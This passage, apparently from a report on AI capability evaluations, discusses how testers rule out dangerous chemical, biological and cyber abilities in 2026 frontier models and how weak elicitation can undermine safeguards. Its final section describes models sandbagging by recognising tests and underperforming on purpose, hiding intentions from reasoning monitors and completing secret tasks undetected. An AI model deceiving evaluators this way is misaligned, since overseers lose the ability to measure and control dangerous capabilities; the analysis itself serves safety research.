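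Weak elicitation at this stage could also undermine the safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard was not meant to stop either state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic or about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic left them out because further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. If testers elicited the model poorly in that testing, Anthropic could leave its weights exposed to the attackers who would gain most from stealing them.

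Testers also have to allow for more capable attackers at the upper threshold. The lower one concerned people with an undergraduate science degree, and the upper one moderately resourced state programs with their own experts. These programs could fine-tune a stolen model, pay for very long runs and recognise a good answer among ten bad ones, so g has to include gains that a novice could never achieve. The distance is greater at first, but the testers also need more expertise.

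OpenAI has no level above Critical, so after September it had no higher cybersecurity level to rule out for Astra, and the question became whether its safeguards were good enough. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on other protections, such as classifiers that detect harmful activity, to stop attacks that get past the model's refusals.

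### Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic gives two reasons for this conclusion in the system card's summary. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic does not say there how hard its testers tried to overcome these weaknesses, for example with fine-tuning or a better scaffold.

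The finding therefore depends heavily on the finding for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Anthropic based that earlier judgment on automated tests, such as designing RNA sequences, and on evaluations run by people, and held it "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that the determination rested mostly on the model's failures in sessions with expert and non-expert testers. The model had not shown strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance.

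Such sessions are a form of elicitation, since a skilled person can rephrase a question, correct a misunderstanding and follow up a promising answer. But the result depends on who the testers are and how long they work, and it gives no score for calculating a distance. Anthropic instead argued that a model needs certain abilities to replace a rare expert and that Opus 5.5 lacks some of them. This approach works even when models score near the top of the automated tests. But an ability that is missing in one set-up may appear in another. Poor judgement might improve if several copies of the model criticised one another's plans, as in some scaffolds that UK AISI tries.

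Anthropic had also changed the threshold itself in 2026. According to thezvi, the threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, but version 3.3 of the policy required that a model could functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. He called this strictly harder to pass and therefore a weakening of the policy. Anthropic's reason was that it considered expertise the limiting factor in developing new weapons. thezvi replied that many other barriers also protect the public, and that a model could lower those without replacing a leading virologist.

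The change probably affected the outcome in June. Anthropic concluded then that Claude Mythos 5 did not have CB-2 capabilities, but in *Claude Fable 5* it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift, or help, well-resourced threat actors, which is close to the old wording of the threshold as thezvi describes it. Raising T makes M + g < T easier to satisfy without any change in the model or the testing, so comparing results over time requires checking the threshold, the model and the testing.

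Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so a mistake about CB-2 would do less harm than if it had released the model without safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. In the system card's summary, Anthropic reports that external testing was consistent with its conclusion about automated research, but makes no similar statement about weapons.

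### Models that hold back

A model might also hide an ability by recognising a test and doing badly on purpose. Let h be the amount by which it lowers its score. To rule the model out, testers then need

M + g + h < T

The usual ways to strengthen elicitation, such as better tools, longer runs and extra attempts, may not reduce h, because a model that is trying to fail can fail every time. If the model might be holding back, a score that stays flat through many changes to the scaffold no longer suggests that g is small, because holding back would produce the same result. A large distance is also weaker evidence, because the model could have chosen to score low.

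thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.6 can often distinguish a test from real use even when it does not say so. He agrees that this is not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that later models will recognise tests more often and mention it less.

In its report on sabotage risks, Anthropic (2025) gave three reasons for thinking that Claude Opus 4 was not hiding its ability to carry out long tasks. First, the company had trained it very hard to perform well, and it would probably be difficult for a model to underperform throughout that training. Second, looking unreliable would serve few purposes, since people would use the model less and trust it with less. Third, Opus 4 fitted a trend of gradual improvement, so faking would have required a sudden jump from unreliable models to a reliable one that pretended to be unreliable.

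These reasons are convincing for ordinary software work but weaker for weapons tests. Companies train their models to refuse many dangerous biology requests, so training is less likely to have exposed a hidden ability in that area. A model could also benefit from looking incapable in such a test, because it might get fewer restrictions. The argument from gradual improvement depends on progress staying gradual, and Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

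Anthropic also relied on reading the model's reasoning. To hold back unnoticed in the three tests of sabotage skills, Opus 4 would have had to recognize that it was being tested and decide to underperform without writing any of this down. In one of the tests, it could not avoid mentioning its secret task when extended reasoning was on. But Anthropic admitted that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and said it had moved away from this practice in newer models. It expected that models might soon be able to subvert many of its checks.

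By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that its monitoring found no cases of Mythos 5.1 underperforming on purpose. However, the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret tasks without detection. Anthropic took these abilities as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, so the absence of detected cases was less reassuring than it would have been for Opus 4.

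Developers can also examine a model's internal computations, so they don't have to rely only on what it writes. Anthropic included such an analysis in the Mythos 5.1 card to help assess how far readers could rely on its alignment tests. In 2025, it wrote that it would depend more on this kind of evidence if it had no experience with similar earlier models.
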